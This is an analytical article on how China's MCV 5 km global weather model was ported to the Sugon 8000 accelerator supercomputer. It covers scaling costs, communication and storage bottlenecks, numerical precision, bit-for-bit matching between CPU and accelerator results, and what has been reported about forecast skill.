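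Changing the grid spacing multiplies the work by the cube of the ratio of the old spacing to the new. The table applies this rule with the sound-crossing time step from the illustration above.

| Grid spacing | Columns | Steps in 10 days | Time per step in a one-hour run | Work compared with 5 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 km | 3.3 million | 24,000 | 153 ms | 0.064 |
| 5 km | 20 million | 59,000 | 61 ms | 1 |
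| 3 km | 57 million | 98,000 | 37 ms | 4.6 |
| 1 km | 510 million | 294,000 | 12 ms | 125 |

Going from 12.5 to 5 km therefore takes about 16 times as much computation, or 39 times as much if the layers become thinner in the same proportion. The rule applies to the same model run on two grids, so it can't be used to compare MCV with GRAPES, whose method allows longer time steps.

SD3's results roughly match the rule. Its 1.5 km grid is eight times finer than its 12 km grid, so the work should rise 8³ = 512 times. Liang and colleagues ran the fine grid on 64 times as many GPUs, which kept the number of columns per GPU the same, and the model simulated 7.3 times fewer days per day of running time. GPU time per simulated day therefore rose about 460 times (64 × 7.3). This is slightly less than 512, probably because the longer time step, used for slow processes, shrank only 2.5-fold.

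### Why more processors help less and less

More processors can handle part of the extra work a finer grid requires. If the grid has four times as many columns, four times as many processors can share them. When Liang and colleagues increased both the columns and the GPUs 64-fold and kept the time step fixed, the model retained 84% of its speed.

But extra processors cannot run the extra steps in parallel, because step 1,001 needs the result of step 1,000. A model that halves its spacing and uses four times as many processors still takes twice as long. To finish in the same time, it needs eight times as many, each holding half as many columns and completing every step in half the time. On this basis, a 3 km forecast in an hour would take 17,800 accelerators of the kind used in September. A 1 km forecast would take 480,000, nearly five times as many as the Sugon 8000 has. Both figures are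 minimums, because they assume constant efficiency and accelerators become less efficient as more are added.

One reason is halo exchange, in which each accelerator gets values from its neighbours. If 3,840 accelerators share 20 million columns, each holds about 5,300, a square of 73 by 73. It also needs values from the ring of columns just outside that square, which contains about 300 columns, or 6% as many as the square holds. With four times as many accelerators, each square would be half as wide, and the figure would rise to about 11%. With all 100,000 accelerators, each square would be only 14 by 14, and the figure would be about 30%. MCV probably needs a wider ring, because its patches exchange a layer one cell deep and a cell is two points wide. If the accelerators do the same, the percentages roughly double.

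The size of the ring accounts for only part of the lost time. Every message also has a start-up delay that does not shrink with its length. An accelerator needs plenty of columns to keep its thousands of arithmetic units busy. Each exchange also makes processors wait for slower neighbours, such as those whose columns contain complicated clouds.

SD3 shows how large the combined loss can be. On the 1.5 km grid, Liang and colleagues increased the number of GPUs eightfold, from 3,072 to 24,576, but the model ran only 3.1 times faster. On the 12 km grid, going from 48 to 384 GPUs made it 4.0 times faster. They attribute this mainly to communication, which takes a growing share of the time as each GPU has less to compute. In the largest run on each grid, each GPU held about 9,200 columns. In the September forecast, each accelerator held little more than half as many, so communication probably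 mattered a great deal there too.

Some models lose much less efficiency. *Establishing a non-hydrostatic global atmospheric modeling system (iAMAS) at 3-km horizontal resolution* (2021) reports tests on a Chinese Sunway supercomputer in which 20 times as many processes ran the model roughly 15 times faster, about 76% of the ideal speed-up. In the largest test, each process would have had only about 110 cells. The paper estimates that a process with *N* cells has a surrounding halo of 4√(π*N*) cells, which gives 74 here, or two-thirds as many as the process's own. This probably did so little harm because a Sunway process uses only part of a chip and computes far more slowly than a modern GPU, so communication took a smaller share of the total time. Faster processors speed up the forecast, but they also make it harder to gain further speed by adding more of them. The test also timed a single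 step, which excludes the time spent writing results.

Writing results is a good example of a more general limit, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl described in 1967. If a fraction *s* of the running time does not benefit from extra processors and the rest benefits perfectly, then *n* times as many processors make the program faster by a factor of

1/(*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*)

Suppose that a forecast takes 60 minutes, of which 54 are computing and 6 are writing to storage, so *s* = 0.1. The 54 minutes is an assumption, but the 6 minutes comes from 证券时报, which reports that the 200 GB of output from one forecast took that long to write before Sugon reworked the storage, and 10 seconds afterwards. With 6 minutes of writing, four times as many processors cut the forecast to 19.5 minutes, which is only 3.1 times faster, and no number of processors could bring it below 6 minutes. If writing takes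 only 10 seconds, the same fourfold increase makes the forecast almost exactly four times faster. The example assumes that the model stops while it writes. Many models avoid much of this delay by handing their results to separate processes and continuing to compute.

Amdahl's formula can also estimate how much of the running time does not shrink as processors are added. Under the formula, SD3's 3.1-fold speedup from eight times as many GPUs corresponds to 23% of the original running time staying fixed. In that case, even an unlimited number of GPUs would have made the 3,072-GPU run only 4.4 times faster. This estimate is rough because communication time changes with the number of processors. Xinhua noted more generally in its report on the September forecast that adding processors "may not speed up the entire forecast proportionally".

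### Why about an hour

A weather service starts its forecast from the state of the atmosphere at a fixed time, such as midnight UTC, but it cannot begin computing then because observations, especially from satellites, take time to arrive. It waits until a set cut-off, then assimilates the observations before starting the main model. A later cut-off brings in more observations and usually gives a better starting state, but every minute of waiting delays the forecast or leaves less time for computing.

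Users of one set of products from ECMWF, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, wait more than seven hours for the day-10 forecast. Under the delivery schedule updated in May 2026, it goes out at 07:20 for the midnight run and at 19:20 for the noon run. Day 15 follows 20 minutes later, so if release times keep pace with the model, computing accounts for only a small part of the wait.

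ECMWF's *Minutes matter* explains that the centre measures its delivery targets in minutes for the fields that national weather services need to start their own models or trigger warning systems. ECMWF's *Atmospheric Model high resolution 15-day forecast* lists four runs a day, so a new forecast is due every six hours.

The US National Weather Service compared candidates for its next global model in 2015, and its *AVEC Level 1 Benchmarking Report* (2015) gives the operational requirement as 8.5 minutes per forecast day, or 85 minutes for 10 days. CEMC appears to use the same standard. Jiang cited an American limit of 85 minutes to 郑 and said that even a relaxed limit could not exceed two hours. The article gives the 85 minutes as the time for a single forecast day, which must be a mistake, since 10 days would then take 14 hours. Computing a 10-day forecast in an hour means 6 minutes per forecast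 day, which is well within the American requirement.

Conventional processors could meet the limit only in very large numbers. Jiang estimated that a 5 km forecast in two hours would need nearly 100,000 CPUs, which would be hard to provide for daily forecasting. The article doesn't make clear whether that figure counts whole chips or the cores inside them.

CEMC estimates that the forecast would take 21 hours on its existing CPU system, which would be unworkable. Users would get the first forecast day after about two hours, but day 5 would take more than ten, and by then newer observations would be available to start another run. With a new run every six hours, the centre would also have to run four forecasts at once, each on its own set of processors.

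Even a one-hour run leaves limited time to recover from a fault. If a run failed after 30 minutes and had to restart from the beginning, it would finish after 90 minutes and miss the American limit. Models therefore save their complete state at intervals so that a failed run can resume from the last save, though saving also takes time.

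## The Sugon 8000 and the transfer of the model to it

A 5 km forecast would need an impractical number of conventional processors, so CEMC needed a machine with accelerators, and Sugon was building one. Sugon declared the Sugon 8000 complete on 10 July 2026 and connected it to the National Supercomputing Internet the same day, according to 陈 (2026), *国内首个十万卡AI超集群“曙光8000”来了*, in the newspaper Science and Technology Daily. The National Supercomputing Internet is a scheme for sharing computing power and scientific software between centres and selling them online. Its founding consortium wanted the scheme to support itself with income from these services, according to the white paper *超算互联网白皮书* (2024). The Zhengzhou site is the scheme's "core node", and universities, companies and individuals can use the machine.

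The forecast announcement came 67 days after the completion ceremony. 证券时报 reported that the result took little more than a month, probably counting either from a later start of regular service or to the run rather than the announcement.

Much of the engineering went into connecting and cooling the chips. 杨 (2026), who visited the site for the China Securities Journal, reports in *探访国家超算互联网核心节点* that each link in the network, scaleFabric, carries 400 gigabits per second and that a message takes as little as 0.9 microseconds from end to end. The network lets one computer read or write another's memory without interrupting that computer's processor. A single scaleFabric network can connect more than 110,000 accelerators. The storage system, ParaStor, spreads files over many devices that work in parallel. 陈 reports that it took first place in two categories of the 2026 IO500, a ranking of storage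 systems for supercomputers.

The chips sit in a clear liquid that boils at their surface, and the vapour carries the heat away. Cooling and other overheads add only about 4% to the electricity that the computers use. Li Bin, a senior vice-president of Sugon, told Yang that the steady temperature also makes the components more reliable.

The figure of 100,000 accelerators comes from Sugon. Wang and Ma (2026), in *China unveils first 100,000-card AI supercluster hardware, showcases 10 frontier research applications*, more cautiously describe the system as "capable of supporting over 100,000". They also write that more than 20 applications had run on the full system by October. Using so many accelerators on a single job is difficult, and Li said in July that no large AI model could yet use that many. The weather forecast used 3,840 accelerators, which made it a fairly small job for this machine.

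陈, 杨 and the September and October articles about the forecast don't name the accelerator or give its speed in 64-bit arithmetic, memory size or memory bandwidth. 陈 mentions "Hygon and other" Chinese chips, and 杨 counts six kinds in the whole system without listing them. Hygon, a Chinese chip designer, makes CPUs and GPU-like accelerators called DCUs, so the forecast probably ran on DCUs. Without the chip's speed and memory bandwidth, nobody outside the project can work out how much of the hardware's capacity the model used.

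### Precision and memory

The Sugon 8000 can calculate with 64-bit numbers, 8-bit numbers and several sizes in between. Many computing centres run simulation and AI on separate machines or separate parts of one machine. Bu Jingde of Sugon said in *从“算得快”到“算得准又用得上”* (卢, 2026) that the Sugon 8000 has no such division, because each chip handles several precisions and all jobs share the same network, storage and scheduling. He said that more than 40% of its current applications combine simulation and AI.

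Jiang Qingu of CEMC told Zheng that large AI models use 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, while weather models need 64 or 32 bits. Weather models need the extra precision because they add up very small changes. For example, if air at 283 kelvin (about 10 °C) is cooling by 0.6 degrees an hour, its temperature falls by 0.0015 degrees in a 9-second step. In the most common 16-bit format, the numbers near 283 are 0.25 apart, so the computer subtracts 0.0015, rounds the result to 283 again, and the air never cools, however many steps the model takes. With 32 bits, the spacing is about 0.00003 degrees, and rounding can change each step's cooling by up to 1%. With 64 bits, the error is too small to matter.

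Modellers can reduce the problem by storing departures from a reference state, as MCV does for some quantities, because floating-point numbers are more closely spaced near zero. They can also use 32 bits in the less sensitive parts of a program. But 16 bits are too few for most of the calculation.

AI training, too, involves small changes, since the program adjusts the network's weights slightly at each step. It usually keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights so that rounding doesn't erase these adjustments. Most of the work, however, is calculating which way to adjust the weights. The program estimates this from a small random sample of the training data, so the estimate is already noisy, and a little rounding error makes hardly any difference.

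Memory speed is the other reason that a good AI chip may be poorly suited to weather models. The simplest time step, *q*(new) = *q*(old) + Δ*t* × *R*, reads two numbers, does one multiplication and one addition, and writes one number. With 64-bit numbers, that is 24 bytes of memory traffic for two operations. Suppose an accelerator can move 1,000 GB per second to and from its memory and perform 10 trillion operations per second. These are round figures for a powerful chip, not Sugon's. The memory could supply data for about 42 billion such steps per second, or 83 billion operations, so more than 99% of the chip's arithmetic capacity would be idle.

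Most of a neural network's work is matrix multiplication, which reuses each number many times. Multiplying two matrices of 1,000 rows and columns takes about 2 billion operations on 3 million numbers, including the result, or nearly 700 per number. Chip designers therefore add special units for multiplying matrices. Bu says in *国之重器！它“大尺度”支撑起十大世界级科研应用* (赵, 2026) that Sugon's units also work at 64 and 32 bits, and that they speed up a simulation of 3.6 trillion atoms that uses a machine-learned model of the forces. MCV's dynamical core does little matrix multiplication, so it probably gained much less from these units. Real weather code does more arithmetic per number than the simple step above, but memory speed usually still limits it.

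### Export controls and "all-domestic"

The United States put Sugon and Hygon on its Entity List in June 2019, so suppliers need a licence to sell them American technology. In October 2022 it extended the restriction to many chips that foreign factories make for them with American software or equipment. The 2024 white paper on the supercomputing network refers to a worsening "blockade" without naming either company. It proposes focusing less on having the fastest machine and more on leading in what the machines achieve, which helps explain why Sugon publicised a weather forecast and gave no 64-bit speed.

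Sugon and the Chinese press call the Sugon 8000 "all-domestic". For the parts they describe, this means that Chinese companies supplied the processors, network, storage and cooling. The articles don't name the factories that made the chips, the source of the memory chips or the software used to design the processors. Chinese suppliers may also use foreign designs. Hygon's first CPUs, for example, used a design licensed from the American company AMD. When 卢 asked whether China had basically solved the problem of making its own hardware, Sugon vice-president Cao Zhennan declined to say it had, because needs and technology keep changing.

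### Moving the code

A weather model written for CPUs has to be adapted to run on accelerators. A CPU has a few dozen powerful cores, each of which can follow a complicated sequence of instructions. An accelerator has thousands of simple arithmetic units, which work efficiently only when large groups of them perform the same operation on different data. Programmers therefore have to find the loops whose iterations are independent and have the accelerator run those iterations in parallel.

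The MCV team did this with OpenACC, a set of instructions to the compiler, the program that translates source code for a particular processor. In Fortran, the language of most weather models, the simple time step could look like this:

```
!$acc parallel loop
do i = 1, n
   qnew(i) = q(i) + dt * r(i)
end do
```

A compiler that supports OpenACC treats the first line as an instruction to spread the loop over the accelerator, while an ordinary CPU compiler treats it as a comment and produces a normal loop. 三北 describes the result as one code that can run in two ways.

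The alternative is to rewrite the program in a language made for accelerators, which gives programmers closer control of the hardware and often produces faster code. But CEMC would then have two versions of MCV, and whenever a scientist changed a cloud formula in one, someone would have to make the same change in the other and check it. A single code avoids that work and still runs on the weather service's existing CPU computers. Code with directives still needs tuning, and the team adjusted the accelerated loops to suit the chip.

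An example in 张's *基于 DCU 的 OpenMP Offload 多卡编程实践* shows where a simple port to DCU accelerators goes wrong. It uses OpenMP, a related set of directives, to multiply a list of numbers by a constant. One directive copies the data from the CPU's memory to the accelerator and back after the loop. This is harmless for one loop, but a weather model runs a great many loops at every step and would repeat the copying for each one.

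The copying time can be estimated for a 5 km grid. If each accelerator holds 5,300 columns with 90 layers, one quantity in 64-bit numbers takes up 3.8 MB. The loop above uses three such arrays, or 11.4 MB. Copying them takes about 0.46 milliseconds at 25 GB per second, a plausible speed for the link between a CPU and an accelerator. Copying the data for twenty such loops would use up the roughly 9 milliseconds available for each evaluation of the equations, leaving no time for calculation. The accelerator can read the same 11.4 MB from its own memory in about 0.01 milliseconds if that memory moves 1,000 GB per second.

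The remedy is to copy the data to the accelerator once, at the start, and leave it there. *国产异构系统上 HPL 的优化与分析* (水, 2021) reports doing this on an earlier Sugon prototype with HPL, the standard speed test for supercomputers, which solves a large system of linear equations. Keeping the whole matrix in the accelerators' memory removed the transfer bottleneck, and the program reached 71.1% of the theoretical speed on 512 nodes. A weather model would not come near that percentage, because HPL is mostly matrix multiplication, but it would gain the same advantage from leaving the data in place.

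Almost all of a weather model has to move to the accelerator. If the dynamical core ran there and the cloud formulas stayed on the CPU, the model would have to copy the state of the atmosphere back and forth between the two processors whenever it updated its clouds. Also, by Amdahl's law, if the part left on the CPU took 30% of the original running time, the whole model could run at most 3.3 times as fast, however fast the accelerator. The team moved the dynamics, the parameterizations and the interpolation routines, each of which poses a different problem.

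The explicit horizontal part of the dynamics suits an accelerator best, because each accelerator can apply the same formula to all 477,000 of its grid points at once. The implicit vertical equation links the points in a column, and the usual way to solve it works through the layers one after another. Only the 5,300 columns on each accelerator can then be solved in parallel, which is barely enough to occupy its thousands of arithmetic units.

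Parameterizations also work mostly column by column, and they contain many branches. A column with a thunderstorm needs calculations that a column of clear air can skip. But an accelerator's units execute instructions in groups, so the units handling clear air have to wait while others in their group calculate the storm. The code for radiation and clouds also tends to be long, old and written by many people, so converting it takes a lot of work.

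Interpolation involves less arithmetic, but it reads values from scattered places in memory, and accelerators are fastest when neighbouring units read neighbouring values. 三北 does not specify which interpolation the team moved. That interpolation probably includes filling the ghost cells where the six patches of the grid meet, since the core has to do that throughout the run.

The team also changed how the program uses the accelerator's memory. Weather code creates many temporary arrays and soon discards them. This takes little time on a CPU, but on an accelerator each request for memory can force other work to stop. If a request took 0.1 milliseconds and each evaluation made 20 of them, they would take up 2 of the 9 milliseconds. A memory pool avoids most of this delay. The program reserves a large block of memory once, then assigns pieces of it as needed and reuses them. The pool permanently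 occupies some memory, but this matters little here because the five main quantities fill only about 19 MB on each accelerator, and even hundreds of temporary arrays would fit in a few gigabytes.

The team improved direct communication between accelerators for the halo exchange between neighbouring pieces of the grid. In a simple port, an accelerator copies its edge values to its CPU, which sends them to another CPU, which copies them to the neighbouring accelerator. With direct communication, the values go from one accelerator's memory to the other's. Programs can also combine several small messages into one and calculate the interior of each piece while the edge values are being sent, but the accounts of MCV aren't detailed enough to show whether it does either.

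Direct transfers cannot fully explain the faster communication. The five main quantities for a ring of 300 columns take up about 1.1 MB, which the network could send in about 22 microseconds at its full 400 gigabits per second. That is a tiny part of 9 milliseconds. Several accelerators may share one link, and each exchange may include more data, but most of the lost time was probably spent collecting scattered edge values into messages, starting the transfers and waiting for slower neighbours, all of which software can reduce.

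The last change was to the output. 陶 reports that Sugon used all-flash storage in several tiers. This lets the model write its results to fast devices and continue running, while other software later moves older data to cheaper ones.

### Matching the CPU results

Moving so much code creates many opportunities for mistakes, which can be hard to see in a weather model. A wrong sign in one cloud formula may still produce a realistic-looking map. According to 三北, the team tested individual routines, then the complete model, then compared checksums and finally drew maps of a 10-day forecast. The strictest test required the CPU and the accelerator to produce identical binary results. Sugon also claims that the different processors' results agreed "strictly".

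Two correct programs usually don't agree to the last digit, because computers round after every operation. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits can get either 100 or 101 when it adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it first adds 0.4 and 0.4 to get 0.8, it then rounds 100.8 to 101. Both orders are legitimate, and the second gives a result closer to the true sum of 100.8. A 64-bit computer has the same problem around the sixteenth digit.

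A CPU typically adds a long list of numbers from beginning to end. An accelerator splits the list among its units, each of which adds up a part, and then combines the partial sums. If it combines them in whatever order they finish, even two runs on the same accelerator can give different results.

Other differences arise within a single formula. Many processors can multiply two numbers and add a third, rounding only once at the end. With three digits and rounding after each step, 1.23 × 1.23 is 1.5129, which rounds to 1.51, and subtracting 1.51 leaves zero. A processor that rounds only at the end gets 0.0029. Different manufacturers' software libraries can also give results that differ in the last digit for functions such as logarithms and exponentials, which cloud and radiation formulas use constantly.

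These differences start in the sixteenth digit but grow because the atmosphere is chaotic. After enough simulated days, two runs that initially differed only by rounding will place individual storms differently. A developer who sees different storms on day 8 cannot easily tell whether the accelerator code has a bug or just rounds differently. If the two versions are supposed to match exactly, any differing bit suggests a bug, and the developer can trace it to the first routine where the results differ.

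Programmers can get an exact match by removing the causes of the differences. They can make both processors add numbers in the same fixed order, for example in pairs, then pairs of pairs. They can switch off combined multiplication and addition, use the same code for logarithms and exponentials on both chips, and stop the compiler from rearranging formulas. For long sums, they can also convert the values to integers of a fixed scale, since integer addition gives the same result in any order as long as the total fits. Most of these measures slow the program somewhat.

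MCV's design makes the task easier. The core calculates each new value from a few neighbours by a fixed formula, so the order of additions matters in fewer places than in GRAPES. GRAPES solves a global equation, which usually involves repeated sums over the whole grid, and a change in the last digit of any sum affects the whole field. Still, none of the published accounts explains how the team achieved the match.

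They also don't specify which runs matched. Comparing a full 10-day forecast at 5 km would have required a CPU run of about 21 hours, which is feasible for a test, but the team may have compared runs on a coarser grid or runs of only a few hundred steps. Developers often keep a strict setting for tests and a faster one for daily use, so the version that finished within the hour may have differed slightly from the one that matched.

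If the match does apply to the timed version, the accelerators cannot have saved time by using fewer digits than the CPU version or skipping part of the physics, because either would change the results. Both versions could still have used 32-bit numbers.

A bit-for-bit match is very good evidence of a faithful port, at least for the parts of the code that the test exercised, but only comparison with the actual weather can show whether the model forecasts well. An error in the original cloud formulas or in the starting data would appear identically on both machines. 三北 concludes that the match guarantees a forecast with no loss of accuracy and completely reliable results. The claim about accuracy is right if "loss" means loss compared with the CPU version, but the claim about reliability does not follow from the match.

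### Whether the reported gains agree

The articles give at least eight figures for the speedup, almost none with a full description of what the team compared.

| Reported gain | Given by | Missing information |
|---|---|---|
| About 21 hours on CPUs, under 1 hour on the Sugon 8000 | 证券时报, 陶 | Which CPU system, and how many processors |
| Communication module 3.7 times faster | 三北 | Its share of the running time |
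| Overall communication about 3 times better | 赵 | The starting point and the measure |
| Use of computing resources up 10% | 三北 | The starting level, and whether this means per cent or percentage points |
| Input and output improved by over 30% | 三北 | The starting point |
| Storage reading and writing about 30 times better | Sugon | The starting point |
| 200 GB written in 10 seconds instead of 6 minutes | 证券时报, 陶 | How often this happens in a forecast |
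| 200 times faster overall | 陶 | What the slower version was |

The 21-hour figure is the most informative, but it is unclear whether it was measured or estimated. 证券时报 attributes it to an estimate by CEMC, which could be based on a shorter run or a coarser grid. 陶 writes that the model takes about 21 hours on the weather administration's CPU platform, as if someone had timed it. "CPU platform" could refer to any of several machines. Slides that Deng, of the administration's information centre, presented at a 2025 workshop show five systems, dating from 2018 and 2023, with a combined speed of more than 60 petaflops, or 60 million billion operations per second.

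Cutting the time from 21 hours to one is a 21-fold speedup, but the two machines differ in size, so one accelerator is not necessarily 21 times as fast as one CPU. If the 21-hour figure refers to a small part of an old system, much of the speedup comes from using more hardware.

Jiang told Zheng that a two-hour run would need an estimated total of nearly 100,000 CPUs, which amounts to about 200,000 CPU-hours. The September run took at most about 3,840 accelerator-hours. By this rough comparison, one accelerator did the work of about 52 "CPUs". On the same estimate, and assuming perfect scaling, the 21-hour run would have used about 9,500 CPUs.

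This comparison depends on whether Jiang was counting chips or cores. The weather administration's 2018 machines have 16 cores per chip. If Jiang meant cores of this kind, one accelerator matched just over three CPU chips, and the 21-hour run used only about 600 chips, against 3,840 accelerators. If Jiang meant whole chips, one accelerator matched 52 of them. That would be surprisingly high, because memory speed limits this type of program and an accelerator's memory is typically only about ten times as fast as a CPU's. Jiang therefore seems more likely to have meant cores. In that case, most of the 21-fold gain came from using more chips, and the rest from using faster ones.

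The reported communication speedups of 3.7 times and 3 times are compatible. The first may apply to one module and the second to all communication, or the second may be a cautious rounding of the first. The two figures imply similar speedups for the whole forecast. If communication originally took half the running time, the forecast would run 1.57 times faster with the first figure and 1.5 times faster with the second.

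Storage speed rose from about 0.56 GB per second (200 GB in 6 minutes) to 20 GB per second (200 GB in 10 seconds). This 36-fold gain roughly matches Sugon's "about 30 times" but not 三北's "over 30%", since a 30% faster system would still have taken 4.6 minutes. 三北 may have written "30%" where the original had "30 times", or the percentage may describe something broader than writing these files.

A larger uncertainty is how much data the model writes. 证券时报 gives 200 GB as the output of a single forecast, while 陶 says the model has to write 200 GB every 10 seconds while it runs. Both were reporting what Bu told them, and the second version could be a garbled form of "200 GB in 10 seconds". With 20 million columns, 90 layers and 32-bit numbers, one quantity at one moment takes 7.2 GB, so 200 GB holds about 28 such quantities. That is a reasonable amount for one snapshot of the atmosphere but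 very little for ten days, unless the model saves only selected layers or compresses its files heavily. The table therefore adds a possible middle reading, in which the model writes one such snapshot for every three hours of forecast, or 80 in all.

| If the model writes 200 GB | Total output | Writing time before | Writing time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once per forecast | 0.2 TB | 6 minutes | 10 seconds |
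| Every 3 forecast hours | 16 TB | 8 hours | 13 minutes |
| Every 10 seconds for an hour | 72 TB | 36 hours | 1 hour |

The new storage saved a few minutes in the first case, but in the other two the forecast would have missed its deadline without it. The first case is closest to what any of the articles states directly. The last is hard to believe, because the storage would have to write at full speed for the entire run. But 陶 calls storage and output an especially prominent challenge in weather forecasting, which makes more sense if writing the results could have taken hours.

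Even combined, the tuning gains fall far short of the "200 times" that Bu quoted to 陶. If the finished forecast takes 60 minutes, half of it communication and half calculation, with one 10-second write, it would take about 150 minutes without the 3.7-fold gain in communication, the 10% better use of the processors and the faster storage. The three improvements together would therefore make the forecast about 2.5 times faster. Even if communication took up almost the whole hour, they would make it less than four times faster.

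A version 200 times slower than the September run would need more than eight days for a 10-day forecast. That version might be the first port to the accelerators, before the team stopped it from copying data back and forth. The 200-fold figure might also compare one accelerator with one CPU core, though Jiang's estimate for the CPUs would then suggest a ratio of about 52. Bu added that the gain was far greater than the increase in memory bandwidth. For a program that depends mainly on memory speed, such a gain on the same number of chips must come partly from better software, so the slower version was probably untuned. The figure is therefore a poor measure of the value of the new hardware alone.

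The articles also omit the forecast's electricity use, which is a large part of the cost of running it several times a day. Bu told 郑 that the weather administration plans to commission a special chip for MCV. For example, he said, a job that now needs more than 2,000 accelerators might need only a few hundred. A special chip could save a lot by leaving out the circuits for AI, but to speed up MCV that much, it would mainly need faster memory, or enough memory on the chip to hold most of the data between steps.

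## What is known about the quality of the forecasts

The bit-for-bit match shows that MCV produces the same forecast on both kinds of processor, but that forecast could still be wrong. To test a model's accuracy, a weather service runs it for many dates and compares each forecast with the analysis for the same time, which is the best estimate of the atmosphere's actual state and is produced later by data assimilation. CEMC has made such comparisons for MCV, and the September and October accounts mention one score from them, the anomaly correlation, without giving its value.

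### Anomaly correlation and "useful" days

The anomaly correlation measures how well the pattern of forecast departures from the seasonal normal matches the pattern of the real ones. Subtracting the normal matters because otherwise any model would score well just by making the poles colder than the tropics. If *f* is the forecast departure at a place and *o* the real one, the score is

AC = Σ(*f* × *o*) / √(Σ*f*² × Σ*o*²)

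where Σ means the sum over all places. A perfect forecast scores 1, and one unrelated to the real weather scores about 0. Working versions also weight each place by the area it represents.

Centres usually apply the score to the height at which air pressure has fallen to 500 hPa, about 5.5 km up, because the highs and lows at that level steer the weather below. Here is an example with four places, in metres:

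| Place | Normal | Forecast | Actual | *f* | *o* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5,500 | 5,560 | 5,560 | +60 | +60 |
| B | 5,600 | 5,620 | 5,560 | +20 | −40 |
| C | 5,400 | 5,360 | 5,360 | −40 | −40 |
| D | 5,700 | 5,660 | 5,720 | −40 | +20 |

The products *f* × *o* add up to 3,600, and the squares in each of the last two columns add up to 7,200, so the score is 3,600/7,200 = 0.5.

This forecast is exactly right at A and C and 60 metres off at B and D, so its squared errors add up to 7,200. Predicting the normal everywhere would give errors of 60, 40, 40 and 20 metres, and their squares also add up to 7,200. When the forecast departures are as large overall as the real ones, the forecast's squared error is 2(1 − AC) times that of predicting the normal. A model that scores 0.5 is therefore no more accurate than a table of seasonal averages. At 0.6 its typical error is 11% smaller than the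 table's, and at 0.8 it is 37% smaller.

Forecasters customarily treat a score of 0.6 as the limit of usefulness, because maps with that score still show most of the large highs and lows in roughly the right places. A model's "useful forecast days" are the days until its average score falls to 0.6. The American weather agency NOAA charts this number for its global model back to 1989 on its page *Global Model Verification (Medium-Range Weather)*. ECMWF's headline score is the number of days until the correlation drops to 0.8, a stricter limit, so it cannot be compared directly with a Chinese or American figure.

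The anomaly correlation misses much of what a 5 km grid is meant to improve. If every forecast departure in the table were half as large, the score would still be 0.5, so a model can make all its weather systems too weak without lowering its score. The usual procedure also removes fine detail. *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) describes the international standard, which compares smoothed fields on a grid with points 1.5° apart, or about 170 km at the equator. One square of that grid can hold more than 1,000 points of a 5 km grid.

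### What CEMC has reported

CEMC checked the quality of more than one forecast, since 赵 and Henan Daily report that the check covered a "batch". 陶 adds that the 5 km model's anomaly correlation is consistent with international standards. 陶 gives this as evidence that the model "computed correctly" in a passage about moving the code, so CEMC may have used the score mainly to check the transfer. Li Xingliang made a stronger claim to 证券时报, that winter predictability matches the international level.

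None of these accounts gives a score, the number of forecasts, their dates, the region covered, or the model that represents the "international level". Winter is also the easiest season for this score in the northern hemisphere, because large, strong weather systems dominate at that time of year. CEMC wants a 5 km grid for downpours and typhoons, which come mostly in summer, but it has reported no summer result.

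The number of forecasts matters because scores vary a lot from day to day. Suppose that scores for day 8 typically differ from their average by 0.15, and that successive days are so alike that a month of daily forecasts provides only as much information as ten independent ones. The monthly average is then uncertain by about 0.15/√10, or 0.05. If the score falls by 0.1 per day at that range, this uncertainty equals half a day of useful forecast. Haiden and colleagues put ECMWF's lead over the other main centres at about a third of a day, so a month's test could miss the difference between the best model and the next. Running two models for the same dates reduces the uncertainty, since days that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other, but outsiders learn little from the result unless they know what the other model was.

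If the test forecasts started from ECMWF's analysis, as research runs often do, MCV's score would partly reflect the quality of European data assimilation. Tests that started from CEMC's own analysis would better indicate the forecast quality that users of a Chinese service would get.

The technical papers by Li and colleagues and their successors do not fill these gaps, because they report only the tests on simplified atmospheres.

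CEMC has published much fuller evaluations of other systems. In *Impacts of the CMA-GFS upgrade from v3.3 to v4.0*, Peng, Li and colleagues compared two sets of ensemble forecasts (groups of forecasts from slightly different starting states) for 31 days in the winter of 2024. The sets differed only in the forecast model. With the newer model, forecasts of moderate and heavy rain over China improved somewhat, and forecasts of light rain hardly changed. Errors in most other quantities stayed about the same or fell, but forecasts of upper-level temperatures in the tropics got worse. Forecasts of 500 hPa height and similar fields, which already differed too much from one another in the first days, differed even more with the newer model. A comparable paper on MCV that included its failures would answer most of the open questions.

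CMA-GFS, the model now in service, is the natural basis for comparison. When version 4.0 passed its pre-operational assessment, the China Meteorological Administration reported that its useful forecasts in the northern hemisphere had exceeded 8 days for the first time. *气象“中国芯”攻坚记* (付, 2026), an article in Science and Technology Daily, reports a further gain of 3 hours in 2025. Reaching the national plan's target of 9 days therefore probably requires extending useful forecasts by most of another day. Weather services have historically gained about a day per decade, so coming close to the target would be a considerable achievement, and the figure should be published.

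The technology site IT之家 says in *中国又一科技领域全球领先* (2026) that the September run provides early verification of the 9-day goal, but a short running time is not evidence of forecast skill on day 9. In 2024, 张, 吕 and colleagues judged in *世界气象中心履职路径及发展状况对比*, a review from within the weather administration, that Chinese numerical prediction still lagged behind that of ECMWF, Britain and Japan.

### Rain and typhoons on a finer grid

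Chen Qiying's claim that a 12.5 km model turns rainstorms into moderate rain is easy to check with numbers. Chinese forecasters call 10 to 25 mm in a day moderate rain and 50 mm or more a rainstorm. Suppose that 100 mm falls on one square of 5 km by 5 km and 8 mm falls on the land around it. A square of 12.5 km by 12.5 km has 6.25 times the area, so its average is

(1 × 100 + 5.25 × 8)/6.25 = 22.7 mm

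With the same total amount of water, a perfect 12.5 km model would therefore forecast moderate rain for the whole square, while a perfect 5 km model could show the 100 mm.

A real model will often put the downpour in the wrong place, and then the finer forecast can score worse. If it predicts the 100 mm one square too far east, it is 92 mm too low in one square and 92 mm too high in the next, and the squared errors add up to about 16,900. The smooth forecast of 22.7 mm everywhere totals only about 7,100 over the same area, although it never warns of a rainstorm. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. A fair test of a 5 km model therefore has to check whether it predicted the right amount of rain near the right place, as well as the error at each point.

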